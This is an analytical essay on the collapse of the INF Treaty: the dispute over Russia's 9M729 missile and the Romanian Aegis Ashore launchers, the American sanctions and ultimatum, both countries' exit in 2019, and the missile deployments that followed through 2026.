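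No neutral body could end this dispute. Besides the United States and Russia, the commission included Belarus, a Russian ally; Ukraine, from which Russia had seized Crimea; and Kazakhstan. Russia's complaint about the land-based Mk-41 launcher had no neutral judge either. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that only military and technical experts could determine whether the launcher could fire cruise missiles, but the treaty provided no independent panel to examine it.

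The two governments also disagreed about who should move first. Washington wanted Russia to begin by destroying the missile, while Moscow wanted both sides to demonstrate their compliance. In the U.S. State Department's *Online Press Briefing with U/S Thompson on INF* (2019), a Danish journalist asked why the United States had not offered access to the Romanian site in return for access to the Russian missile. Thompson answered that there was "no reason to look at systems that are compliant" and that no country except Russia had called the American systems illegal. Washington would have had to treat the two accusations as comparable to accept the exchange Moscow wanted, and Moscow could not accept the American demand without appearing to admit guilt.

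### The proposals for mutual inspection

Some arms-control experts had worked out a more demanding exchange than the one Russia offered in Geneva and discussed it in "track two" talks, unofficial meetings where scholars and former officials try out ideas for governments. Michael Gordon of the Wall Street Journal described it to Thompson at the December 2018 briefing. Russians would inspect Aegis Ashore, and the United States might modify the launchers so they could not fire Tomahawks. Americans would see a 9M729 taken apart, and Russia might then modify the missile to shorten its range.

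Ryan had proposed the American half of this a year earlier. He wanted visible and permanent changes to the land-based Mk-41 so that it could still fire interceptors but nobody could mistake it for a cruise missile launcher. He took the idea from the treaty's rule on the launchers used to test naval missiles from land.

Thompson's objection to a static display was sound, but it is weaker against the experts' version, because inspectors could have measured the fuel tank and examined the engine of a dismantled missile. They would have needed to choose the missile themselves, preferably from a unit in the field, to be sure it was the model Russia had deployed.

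Thompson told Gordon that some of these options had come up in the commission but had made no progress because Russia would not acknowledge that it was violating the treaty. The Americans also had less to gain from an inspection than the Russians did, because they believed they already had proof of the long flights. A missile with a small tank would not have changed their minds, though it might have helped Russia persuade some of their allies. If the American charge was true, Russia had a reason to avoid the experts' version, since measurements of the tank could have confirmed the violation.

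### Whether more diplomacy could have worked

Critics of the American withdrawal thought both governments had given up too soon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019), neither made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement in October 2018. The earlier diplomacy was also less substantial than the figure of 30 approaches suggests. Jon Huntsman, the American ambassador in Moscow, said the missile came up in virtually every high-level meeting, but raising it was not the same as negotiating about it. Patience had worked before, when the Soviet Union began to dismantle an illegal radar in 1990, seven years after the United States had detected it.

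American and British officials replied that Moscow had never meant to give the missile up. The UK Government (2019) wrote that Russia had been growing dissatisfied with the treaty for 20 years and had repeatedly tried to dilute or end its obligations. In its annual compliance report, the U.S. government (2019) dated the effort to October 2004, when Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, that Russia wanted to leave. In February 2007, Ivanov suggested to Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that both countries withdraw. The United States declined this and later proposals to withdraw. Russia then proposed, with American support, extending the ban to all countries, but the proposal failed.

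Russia had a real grievance. Horlohe cited a count of ten other countries that in 2012 had missiles in the banned range or were deploying them. Many had or were developing missiles that could reach Russia, but none had an intermediate-range missile that could reach the United States. Ivanov told Gates that Russia wanted its own intermediate-range missiles in the south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China.

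This history is good evidence that Russia wanted the missile, because much of it comes from statements Russian ministers and generals made before the dispute began. It is weaker evidence that no bargain was ever possible, because Russia openly asked for a way out of the treaty before the first reported test in 2008, when a deal to revise it would probably have been easier than after the missile was deployed.

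By January 2019 the talks had little chance of success, though Washington could still have tested Moscow's intentions by offering to open and modify the Romanian launchers in exchange for the right to dismantle a 9M729 of its choosing. The offer would have caused more delay while the missiles stayed in the field, and Washington would have had to concede, awkwardly, that the launchers needed explaining. Russia would probably have refused, but the allies would then have had a clearer reason to blame Moscow.

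## What pressure the United States applied

Russia could keep denying the violation as long as it faced few consequences for doing so. The United States had to make keeping the 9M729 worse for Russia than giving it up. It imposed its first export sanctions over the missile in December 2017, four and a half years after American diplomats first complained and a year after Russia moved a battalion to an operational base.

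### The hearing of July 2014

On 17 July 2014, twelve days before the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, a House subcommittee met to discuss how to respond. The House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015) contains the testimony of three experts, who had only press reports to rely on. All three advised against leaving the treaty immediately.

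Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, thought Russia wanted to escape the treaty and would treat an American withdrawal as a reward. He wanted Russia to have to end the treaty and take the blame. He also urged President Obama to stop worrying about his plans for further nuclear cuts and to rule out any cut that Russia did not match.

Jim Thomas of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, proposed a new version of NATO's dual-track decision of 1979. American diplomats would try to bring other countries into the treaty or, failing that, amend it to allow conventional missiles with ranges up to 2,000 kilometres outside Europe. At the same time, the Pentagon would study new missiles and ask allies about possible bases. Thomas also suggested that the army put a few intermediate-range missiles on barges or ships and bring them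 ashore if the treaty ended. He argued that the United States would have more leverage if it was visibly ready to leave the treaty.

Steven Pifer, a retired ambassador at the Brookings Institution, wanted other governments to press Russia because its missile threatened their territory far more than America's. He hoped that Angela Merkel and Xi Jinping would raise the issue with Vladimir Putin. In written answers, he said the Pentagon could study a new missile to remind Moscow why it had signed the treaty, but he saw no military need to build one. He would reconsider whether the United States should withdraw if Russia deployed its missile.

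The subcommittee's chairman also asked what economic penalties the president and Congress should impose. Thomas replied that a range of steps was possible and that they would work best if allies joined in, but he did not name specific steps.

### A review without a threat

In December 2014 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the Pentagon was reviewing military responses. According to the Congressional Research Service, these included new American intermediate-range missiles and defences against cruise missiles. The Pentagon sent its findings to the White House in early 2015, and the administration kept them classified.

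The review imposed no direct penalty on Russia, but part of it worried Moscow, which first responded with a threat of its own. On 4 June 2015 the Associated Press reported that the United States might put new land-based missiles in Europe. Brookings' *Calling foul* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said Moscow had "placed much attention" on the report, and that a general on the Russian parliament's defence committee warned that Russia would have to retaliate.

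By December 2015 the Pentagon had moved away from using its plans as leverage. McKeon told Congress that the Pentagon now saw the missile as part of a wider pattern of Russian aggression and would make its military investments "irrespective of Russia's decisions to return to compliance". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this could remove Russia's incentive to comply. A threat can coerce only if the other side can avert it by complying, but Russia would face the same American build-up whether it kept the missile or scrapped it.

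Congress wanted a tougher response, but it put financial pressure on the White House rather than on Russia. Its defence act for 2017 withheld $10 million from the president's executive office until the Pentagon had carried out "meaningful development" of weapons in response to the Russian missile.

### The strategy of December 2017

The Trump administration announced its own policy on 8 December 2017, the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's signing. It would continue diplomacy, penalise the companies behind the 9M729, and begin research on a conventional ground-launched missile of intermediate range. The treaty allowed such research. Unlike the 2015 policy, this one was fully coercive. The administration promised to end both the research and the penalties if Russia complied. The official statement, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Russian Companies Supporting New Cruise Missile Added to BIS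 Entity List* (2018), said the measures were "intended to induce the Russian Federation to return to compliance".

The sanctions followed on 20 December. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security named two Russian companies, Novator and Titan-Barrikady, in its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2017). They had produced the missile and its launcher. From then on, the bureau would review all exports to these companies that were covered by American export rules, and could attach conditions or refuse a licence.

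These sanctions probably did Russia very little harm. They could slow production only if the companies depended on American goods. Both companies, Novator and Titan-Barrikady, were already on the U.S. Department of State's *CAATSA Section 231(d) Defense and Intelligence Sectors* (2017), a list issued on 27 October under a new sanctions law. Anyone who did significant business with a listed company risked at least five penalties, such as limits on loans from American banks, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. State Department Issues Belated List and Guidance*. Foreign firms therefore had reason to avoid them before the INF sanctions began. The October list covered Russia's defence industry in general, so scrapping the 9M729 would not by itself have taken the two companies off it.

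The missile research had more potential to change Moscow's mind, because it could lead to the kind of weapon that had alarmed the Kremlin in 2015, but it began on a small scale. For 2018 Congress told the Pentagon to start developing a road-mobile cruise missile with a conventional warhead. It authorised $58 million for defences against intermediate-range missiles, ways to attack them before launch, and American strike weapons. Senator Tom Cotton had proposed $500 million for similar measures. According to a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, the administration had opposed the congressional plan because it did not want to be tied to one type of missile.

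When NATO threatened in 1979 to deploy missiles, five allied countries were to host them. In 2017 the United States had a research programme but no country to host the missiles it might produce.

### Allied statements and the ultimatum

NATO supported the United States mainly with statements. At their September 2014 summit in Wales, the allies called on Russia to ensure "full and verifiable compliance". In December 2017 they affirmed that the United States was complying and urged Russia to answer the American concerns transparently. The statements made it harder for Russia to present the dispute as an American invention and showed Moscow that the missile had not yet split the alliance. But the allies attached no penalty, and they did not say outright that Russia had broken the treaty until December 2018.

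On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States would suspend its own obligations unless Russia returned to compliance within 60 days. This was the most explicit threat of the dispute, but it had the defect Rademaker had described four years earlier. Suspension would release Russia from a treaty its leaders had complained about for more than a decade, and would hurt Russia only if the United States then deployed missiles within range of Russian territory.

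President Trump had also weakened the ultimatum in advance by announcing in October that the United States would leave, so Russian officials could not be sure that destroying the 9M729 would save the treaty. To comply, they would have had to reverse years of denial within two months and begin scrapping a weapon already in service. The ultimatum might still have worked if Moscow had badly wanted to avoid being blamed for the treaty's collapse, but Trump's announcement meant that Washington would share the blame.

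### What the missile was worth to Russia

Rademaker told the House hearing that when he was in government, Russian officials had complained to him in person, asking why China, North Korea and Iran could have these missiles when Russia could not. He used to answer that North Korea and Iran had them partly because Russia had supplied the technology. In August 2014 Anatoly Antonov, Russia's deputy defence minister, claimed that almost 30 countries, most of them close to Russia, now had such missiles.

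Kühn and Péczeli (2017), in *Russia, NATO, and the INF Treaty*, counted only seven countries with such missiles: China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, North Korea and Saudi Arabia. They argued that these countries had mostly built their missiles to deter one another or the United States. They saw more reason for Russia to worry about China, because China's power was growing and its relations with Russia could change. They noted that Russia could not voice this concern openly, since China was officially its partner.

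Russia could also use the 9M729 against Europe. Russia's legal short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, could reach only the Baltic states and parts of Poland. A missile with a 1,000-kilometre range based near Luga, in north-western Russia, could cover all of Poland, and one with a 2,000-kilometre range could reach Germany.

However, Russia could already hit those targets with other weapons. Kühn and Péczeli pointed to its bombers, its intercontinental missiles and the naval Kalibr. Once Russia had put the Kalibr on ships in all its fleets, it could threaten every European NATO member except Spain and Portugal without the ships leaving port. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

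The 9M729 probably appealed to Russia partly because of its price. Thomas explained in written answers to the House Armed Services Committee that land-based missiles need less sophisticated launchers than those at sea or in the air, so a government can buy many more for the same money. Crews can also move a mobile launcher after firing, which makes it hard to find. Kühn and Péczeli thought relying on ships and aircraft instead would be extremely costly for Russia.

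The missile had political uses too. In September 2014 Yuriy Baluyevskiy, a former head of the Russian general staff, said that such weapons could "cool the heads" of leaders in Poland, Romania and the Baltic states. Governments further west might hesitate to defend their eastern allies if missiles also threatened their own capitals.

American pressure had to outweigh all of this, and extra export controls on two companies were far too weak to do that. A serious threat might have worked, because the 9M729 added so little to what Russia could already destroy. When the United States deployed the Pershing II in Europe in the 1980s, it cut the warning time for an attack on Soviet command posts from about 30 minutes to between eight and ten. Gorbachev later compared the deployment to "holding a gun to our head". If Russia had expected its new missile to bring back that danger, it would have had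 good reason to give the missile up.

### Why Washington held back

That threat was credible only if an ally would host the missiles, because intermediate-range missiles based in the continental United States could reach targets only in the Western Hemisphere. The allies had bad memories of the last deployment. In October 1983, nearly three million people across Europe protested against the American missiles, and several governments came close to refusing them.

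Pifer thought the countries most likely to host American missiles were in Central Europe, where Russia could most easily destroy them in a first strike and other NATO members would probably oppose putting them. He expected Japan to refuse nuclear missiles and South Korea to worry about its relations with China. Thomas was more hopeful and thought a Russian deployment might persuade the allies to accept American missiles again. Neither view could be tested while the United States had no missile to offer.

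Some critics in Washington wanted to pressure Russia by suspending New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, until Russia complied with the INF Treaty. In 2014 the House passed a provision to withhold money for carrying out New START, but Congress dropped it from the final law. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued that suspension would hurt the United States. Russia could stop the inspections and data exchanges that gave Washington its best view of Russian nuclear forces. Russia could also expand its arsenal fairly cheaply because it was developing a missile that could carry many warheads. Russian analysts could make up for lost information by reading American newspapers, but American analysts could not rely on the Russian press in the same way.

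Washington also needed Russian help in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Kühn and Péczeli listed those negotiations among the possible reasons the United States stayed silent for so long before 2014.

The war in Ukraine made it even harder to put pressure on Russia over the missile. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, four months before the United States publicly accused it of violating the treaty, and Western governments imposed sanctions over the annexation. Any new penalty over the missile would add to an existing dispute, and Russia could not expect normal relations in return for scrapping one weapon. Thomas Moore, a former Republican Senate aide, warned in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* against hinting that a withdrawal from Ukraine would excuse the missile.

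### Denying Russia the benefit

Acton proposed that the United States improve its ability to track and shoot down cruise missiles over Eastern Europe, so that the 9M729 would gain Russia nothing. This response did not depend on changing Russia's mind. He suggested using JLENS, an American system of radars on tethered airships that could monitor a large area continuously from high altitude. Under his plan, the United States would announce that it would test the system in an Eastern European country unless Russia took corrective action within about six months. If Russia deployed the missile, the airships could stay permanently, along with more interceptors.

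The plan avoided most of the obstacles to a new American missile. It was legal under the INF Treaty, and an ally would find it easier to accept a radar than a weapon aimed at Moscow. Unlike the Pentagon's 2015 policy, it set a deadline and gave Russia a way to avoid the consequence. If coercion failed, the allies would still be better protected. The plan also fitted a standard that the American negotiator Paul Nitze had set in the 1980s, under which a treaty was verifiable enough if the United States could detect a serious violation in time to "deny the other side the benefit" of it. Pifer endorsed that standard in a written answer after the hearing.

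Denial had weaknesses too. Cruise-missile defence over Eastern Europe would have to cope with Russia's air- and sea-launched missiles as well as the 9M729. Cost, which Thomas raises, also favours the attacker, because Russia could add land-based launchers fairly cheaply while NATO paid for more radars and interceptors.

The subcommittee's chairman cited the head of the Missile Defense Agency as saying that "minor" modifications would let the Aegis Ashore site in Romania defend against the new Russian missiles. But the United States had always told Moscow that the system was not directed against Russia, and adapting it would have undercut that assurance while the two countries were arguing about its launchers.

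The Obama administration aimed to deny Russia a significant military advantage, but it set no public deadline for any particular defence. Congress was still authorising money for 2018 to develop defences against intermediate-range missiles after Russia had begun to deploy the 9M729.

### Whether heavier pressure would have worked

Supporters of a tougher line could argue that the United States wasted the years when pressure was most likely to work. In 2014 Russia could still have stopped before deploying the missile, giving up much less than it would have in 2018. Moore complained that commentators who wanted the United States to imitate Reagan's patience were forgetting that Reagan had deployed missiles as well as negotiated. The Soviet Union gave up its own missiles only after that deployment. Russia's nervousness in June 2015 gives this argument some support.

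The 1980s are an imperfect guide, however. The European Leadership Network commentary pointed out that the Soviet Union never denied having the SS-20, and that allied governments had agreed to host the American missiles. It suggested instead that the United States offer talks with a time limit, perhaps followed by inspections of both sides' disputed systems. Meanwhile, the United States would prepare to send more troops and cruise missiles the treaty allowed to Europe in stages if the talks failed.

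Others doubted that any pressure the allies could accept would have been enough, and Moore himself gave one of the best reasons. People who hoped Russia would return to compliance often cited the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle in 1990. The radar violated the treaty banning most missile defences, and Moore replied that the Soviet Union had probably wanted that treaty more than the United States did. He was not sure that Russia wanted the INF Treaty at all. If it did not, threatening to end the treaty gave it no reason to comply, and the threats that might have worked required allied territory that nobody had offered.

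Those who doubt that pressure would have worked have the better case for 2018, but that year's events are weak evidence of what pressure could have achieved in 2014. The United States hardly tried coercion for the first four years. It then imposed weak sanctions, and finally threatened to leave the treaty, which Russia may have wanted. When it made its accusation in July 2014, it could also have announced a conditional programme of missile research and cruise-missile defence. This would not have required any country to host American missiles, and would have left New START alone. It might have delayed Russia's deployment, but it is much less likely to have ended the Russian missile programme, because Russia had been looking for a way out of the treaty since before it first tested the missile.

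## How both sides left the treaty and what they built afterwards

Russia got out of the INF Treaty without using the withdrawal clause. The United States used it instead, and the treaty ended a little over nine months after President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave.

### The exit, step by step

On 20 October 2018 Trump told reporters that Russia had not honoured the treaty and that "we're going to terminate the agreement". The announcement was unwelcome among US allies. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called it regrettable, and the French foreign ministry warned against hasty unilateral decisions (Taheran, 2019). The announcement had no legal effect, because withdrawal under Article XV required six months' formal notice, which Trump had not given.

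The allies used the delay to ask for more time. According to the White House, Trump consulted German Chancellor Angela Merkel and other leaders in December before giving Russia 60 days to comply. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the deadline on 4 December and declared Russia in material breach. That finding let the United States suspend the treaty without the six months' notice required for withdrawal. Pompeo gave Russia a month less than the Vienna Convention normally requires, but the United States had never ratified the convention and had been raising the missile with Russia since 2013.

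On 2 February 2019, after the deadline ran out, Washington suspended its treaty obligations and gave Russia and the other parties six months' notice that it would withdraw. Notice alone would have left it bound by the treaty until August, but the suspension let it move beyond research on its own missile immediately. The treaty would now end unless Washington changed its mind, and the White House said that only the complete and verifiable destruction of the Russian missiles, their launchers and associated equipment could save it.

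Russia also suspended the treaty but did not give notice of withdrawal. Vladimir Putin said on 2 February that his response would be "symmetrical" and that Russia would also start research and development. He told his foreign and defence ministers not to propose any more talks. On 4 March he signed an order suspending the treaty until the United States "rectifies its violations" or the treaty expires. The American suspension had already released Russia from its obligations, so Putin didn't need to accuse Washington of violations, but doing so let him present Russia as another injured party.

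Merkel hoped to use the six months for negotiations, and Washington could have taken back its notice at any point. The treaty came up again in July at wider US-Russian talks on strategic security in Geneva, but Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov reported "no rapprochement". The withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Pompeo held Russia solely responsible, and three days later Putin put all the blame on the United States.

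Jim Miller, a Pentagon official under President Obama, had warned in October that Trump's handling of the announcement would make the United States look like the country that killed the treaty. The damage among allied governments was smaller than he feared. NATO said in August that Russia bore sole responsibility, and even Sweden, then outside the alliance, called Russian non-compliance the fundamental cause. France was more even-handed, regretting that nobody had found a solution, but it too said Russia had not responded to repeated calls to comply.

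### Why Washington left

Most of the public evidence about why the United States left the treaty comes from statements by officials and members of Congress, who had reasons to make the decision look good or bad. They gave three main explanations, which are compatible with one another.

Defence Secretary Mark Esper gave the official explanation, that the United States would not stay in a treaty Russia was deliberately violating. The terms of the ultimatum support this explanation, because only Russia had to do anything to meet them. If Moscow had destroyed the 9M729, Washington would have found it very hard to explain to its allies why it was leaving anyway. But the breach does not explain the timing well. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in 2014 and stayed in the treaty, and Trump stayed in it for his first 21 months in office. Russia's deployments had made the violation more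 serious since 2014, but they had begun before Trump took office.

China was another reason for the US withdrawal. It had never joined the treaty, and the White House said in February 2019 that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles in the banned range. Three days after giving notice, Trump told Congress that "perhaps we can negotiate a different agreement, adding China and others". If he had only wanted Russia to comply, the old agreement would have been enough. Senator Tom Cotton, who had long questioned the treaty, complained about both Russian cheating and Chinese stockpiling in a single statement.

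In a Heritage Foundation paper, *The Way Forward for the United States in a Post-INF World*, Callender (2019) made the military case for American ground-launched missiles. He argued that China's ground-launched missiles could hit American warships near the South China Sea and American and allied bases in East Asia. Chinese ships and land-based weapons heavily outnumbered American ships there, and American ground-launched missiles would add firepower. He also thought China might reconsider its opposition to a wider ban if these missiles worried it enough.

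When the United States left the treaty, it had nowhere in Asia to put the missiles the treaty had banned. Esper said in August 2019 that he wanted to deploy them in Europe and Asia as soon as possible. Australia's defence minister replied that nobody had asked her government to host them, and South Korea's defence ministry said it had no plan to consider the idea. China's foreign ministry claimed that the Americans' real aim was to escape the treaty's limits and gain a military advantage. China had an interest in saying so, because the treaty had restricted the United States but not China. In February it had rejected a proposal to extend the treaty to more countries.

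Some critics thought the administration disliked arms control itself. Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, accused it of an "ideological aversion" to the subject. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, suspected that John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had pushed for the withdrawal. Some Republicans in Congress did oppose more than the INF Treaty. In late November 2018, Tom Cotton and Liz Cheney introduced a bill against extending New START, which ended in February 2026. Their bill is only indirect evidence of the president's views, however, and the White House said it still supported arms control that was verifiable and enforceable.

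Russia's breach probably made the US exit possible, since without it Washington would have had neither the legal argument nor NATO's support. It is less likely that the breach was enough on its own. The Pentagon also stood to gain from leaving because it wanted missiles in Asia, and distrust of treaties may explain why Trump announced the decision before agreeing on a plan with allies. If the United States wanted to leave partly for reasons unrelated to Russia, its exit is weaker evidence that detected cheating by itself leads both sides to abandon an agreement.

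### Whether leaving punished Russia or freed it

The White House presented the withdrawal as a penalty, saying "Violations must have consequences". Senator Mike Lee used much the same language in August. Jim Cooper, a Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, thought this was backwards and compared Trump to a teacher who finds a student cheating and decides that the test doesn't count.

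Brad Sherman, another House Democrat, made a fuller case for staying in the treaty for the time being and increasing the diplomatic pressure. He argued that once the treaty ended, Russia could deploy both the 9M729 and "many follow-on ones". The United States would get little use from its own freedom to deploy missiles, because American allies in Europe and Asia showed no interest in hosting them. He added that the United States could already deter Russia with nuclear missiles on aircraft and submarines.

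Supporters of the withdrawal answered that Russia had already stopped abiding by the treaty's limits. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House, said he did not think of the United States as pulling out of a treaty that Russia had never obeyed. Merkel disliked the result but told the Munich Security Conference in February 2019 that years of Russian violations had made it unavoidable. Staying in would have restricted only the United States, and could have taught other governments that they could violate a treaty with little consequence.

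Callender argued that leaving the treaty could still bring Russia back to negotiate an updated one. To give Russia a reason to negotiate, the US army would quickly adapt an existing missile, such as the Tomahawk, for launch from a truck, and the United States would improve its defences against cruise missiles in Europe. If Russia hadn't done so within three or four years, Callender thought NATO should consider putting ground-launched missiles with small nuclear warheads in Europe.

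The treaty was still restraining Russia a little. Because Russia denied violating it, it had to hide the missile's range, and by the end of 2018 it had fewer than 100 of the missiles. A large force would have been hard to hide, and Russia couldn't easily boast of the weapon while claiming that it complied with the treaty. Leaving the treaty removed those limits immediately, while the penalty for Russia depended on American missiles that did not yet exist and that no ally had agreed to host.

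The allies soon made the penalty less likely. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said in January 2019 that the alliance would not copy Russia "missile for missile", and in February that it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The foreign minister of Poland, one of the most likely hosts, said his government opposed having missiles on its soil but would follow a joint NATO decision. These assurances helped to keep the alliance together, but Moscow could also infer from them that it would not soon face a new deployment like that of the Pershing II.

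### The American test and the Russian moratorium

On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile the treaty had banned. It must have prepared the test during the suspension, when its obligations no longer applied. Russia and China complained together to the UN Security Council. A former American negotiator of the treaty pointed out in Defense One's *What Happens After the INF Treaty?* that neither country mentioned its own growing deployments. He also warned that either Washington or Moscow could later fit nuclear warheads to its missiles, although both said they planned only conventional ones.

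In his annual address in February 2019, Putin said Russia did not intend to be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He said American missiles there could reach Moscow in 10 to 12 minutes, and that he would have to respond to them. After the treaty ended, he turned this position into a moratorium. According to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025), Russia promised not to deploy missiles in the formerly banned range in any region until American ones arrived there, and invited the United States to do the same.

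The United States and its NATO allies rejected the offer almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. American officials had told the allies that Russia had four battalions of the missile, twice as many as in early 2017. Moscow could claim to be keeping its promise only because it still maintained that the 9M729's range was under 500 kilometres. If NATO had accepted, it would have agreed to have no such missiles in Europe while Russia kept the ones that had caused the dispute.

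In October 2020 Putin tried to meet that objection by suggesting that inspectors could confirm there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad if Russian inspectors could visit the American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. Verifying that a missile is absent from a small territory is much easier than establishing its range from a closed canister. But Kaliningrad was only one possible base. A 9M729 with a range of 1,000 kilometres could reach Warsaw from near Luga, on the Russian mainland, which the inspections would not have covered.

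Russia changed the proposal in December 2021, as it massed troops near Ukraine. Its draft agreement barred each country from deploying the missiles outside its own territory, or anywhere inside it from which they could hit the other's territory. Because of geography, these identical limits would have favored Russia. The draft would have allowed a 9M729 in western Russia, which could reach Warsaw or Berlin but not the United States, while banning every American missile of this kind from Europe. The SS-20 had created almost the same imbalance in the 1970s.

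In January 2022, Washington nevertheless said it was ready to begin discussing limits on these missiles. It was also willing to discuss transparency measures, although it had refused to open the Romanian site to Russia in 2019. The United States withdrew from the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so neither government found out whether the other would have accepted limits that covered the 9M729.

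### American launchers in Asia and Europe

The United States built its new ground-launched systems largely around equipment it already had. The army's Typhon is a mobile launcher that can fire the Tomahawk cruise missile. It uses a version of the Mk-41, the naval launch tube at the centre of Russia's complaint about the missile-defence site in Romania. The navy's Mk-70 puts the same kind of tubes into a shipping container. Dark Eagle, the army's long-range hypersonic weapon, is a separate system.

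Typhon shows that the US Army could build a working land-based Tomahawk launcher from Mk-41 components and the right support equipment. It does not prove that Russia's old accusation was right. Washington had argued that the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment needed to fire Tomahawks, and it fielded Typhon only after the treaty had ended. Still, a Russian planner had some reason to want more than an American assurance that the equipment was missing.

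The navy took an Mk-70 to the Danish island of Bornholm in September 2023 and has returned there since, according to Kommersant's *«Остро дестабилизирующее действие»* ("A sharply destabilising action"). The dates in the table come from Liang, Kommersant and Anews' *Moscow warns US missile deployment in Norway could be targeted* (2026).

| Launcher | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mk-70 | Bornholm, Denmark | September 2023, with later visits |
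| Typhon | Philippines | 2024 |
| Typhon | Australia | July 2025 |
| Dark Eagle | Australia | July 2025 |
| Typhon | Japan | By September 2026 |
| Mk-70 | Trondheim, Norway | August to September 2026 |

Many of these deployments were for exercises and did not establish a permanent force with its own stock of missiles. Still, within five years of the treaty's end, the United States had found Asian partners willing to accept the launchers, despite the cool response to Esper in 2019. Typhon also went to Asia before Europe, which fits the view that competition with China was part of the reason the United States left the treaty.

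The army also extended the range of its ordinary rocket artillery. In October 2021 it tested the Precision Strike Missile, which soldiers fire from a truck-mounted launcher called HIMARS, beyond its original design range of 499 kilometres. The test broke no rule, because the treaty was no longer in force. Russia later pointed out that under the treaty, one test with a banned missile would have made every HIMARS a forbidden launcher. The old ban would now be far harder to restore, because the United States would have to give up the longer-range missile and destroy every HIMARS, or persuade Russia to accept a different rule.

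### Oreshnik and the end of the moratorium

In November 2024 Russia openly used a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine, whereas it had hidden the 9M729. On 1 August 2025, during a visit to Belarus, Putin said that serial production of the missile had begun. Belarus's leader, Alexander Lukashenko, said his country would finish preparing for it that year and receive it in 2026.

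Three days later the Russian foreign ministry announced Russia would no longer observe the moratorium. It cited American progress towards deploying missiles in several regions, including Typhon's visits to the Philippines and Australia, as well as the Mk-70 and the Precision Strike Missile. Ryabkov had warned in 2024, while Typhon was on its way to the Philippines, that American deployments in Europe and Asia would end the moratorium.

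Russia had a partial case for ending its moratorium. It had promised restraint in each region until American missiles appeared there, and American launchers had been to both Asia and Europe. But a visit to the Philippines could free Russia from its promise only in Asia, and the US Navy had brought the Mk-70 to Bornholm almost two years before Russia acted. The timing fits Russia's own plans better, because the moratorium allowed it to produce the Oreshnik but would have made it awkward to station the missile in Belarus, next to three NATO members, before the Americans had deployed anything comparable in Europe.

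Russia probably gave up little under the moratorium, because it had no agreed inspections, it did not apply to the missile NATO was worried about, and Russia could end it at any time. The moratorium still had some diplomatic value, because Moscow could present itself as offering restraint and the United States as refusing it.

### The planned deployment in Germany

The most direct American response to the Russian missiles in Europe was to be a battalion in Germany. At the NATO summit in July 2024, President Biden and Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that the United States would begin periodically deploying units with long-range weapons there in 2026, as a step towards a permanent presence. The units would bring conventional Tomahawks, SM-6 missiles and eventually Dark Eagle. According to The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026), the battalion was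 meant to fill the gap while European countries developed their own missiles.

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon cancelled the planned deployment of a long-range missile unit to Germany and announced the withdrawal of 5,000 troops from the country. *Pentagon cancels planned deployment of long-range missile unit to Germany* (Slayton, 2026) cites a defence official who confirmed the cancellation, and identifies the unit as a field artillery battalion of more than 500 soldiers. The German defence ministry still maintained that month that there had been no "final cancellation", according to Newsbeast's *Η Γερμανία «φορτώνει» Tomahawk απέναντι στη Ρωσία*.

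People close to the decision gave different reasons for it. The Irish Times blamed a quarrel between Trump and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the American war with Iran. Merz pointed to American arsenals depleted by the wars in Iran and Ukraine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany*. *US likely to cancel missile deal with Germany* (Şimşek, 2026) summarises a June Politico report that American officials feared Moscow would retaliate.

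That last claim rests on unnamed officials, and all three reasons could be partly true. But if the officials were right, Russia had deterred the United States from deploying the missiles that were supposed to make Russia regret its violation. In 2019, supporters of withdrawal had expected it to put pressure on Russia.

Germany then decided to buy the weapons itself. On 9 July 2026 Merz told parliament he had agreed with the American government to purchase Tomahawks and station them in Germany. According to *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News, the two governments had signed a letter of intent two days earlier. In it, Washington committed to approving in August the sale of the missiles and their Typhon launchers. Berlin has classified how many of each it will buy.

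In September Politico obtained an internal planning document that put the cost at almost €3.4 billion, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026). The German defence ministry confirmed that the purchase was still planned, but parliament had not yet approved the money. Germany hopes to have the system in service by the end of the decade. European replacements may take longer. Many experts do not expect the missiles Germany and Britain are developing before 2035, according to Anadolu's *How Germany plans to fill deterrence gap after US shelves Tomahawk deployment*, although a senior German general said some weapons of this kind would arrive much earlier.

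### Norway and the offer of talks

The US Navy brought an Mk-70 launcher to Trondheim, Norway, for an exercise with British and Norwegian forces from 26 August to 4 September 2026. The navy has demonstrated the launcher with Tomahawks, but American public materials don't show whether any missiles came with it.

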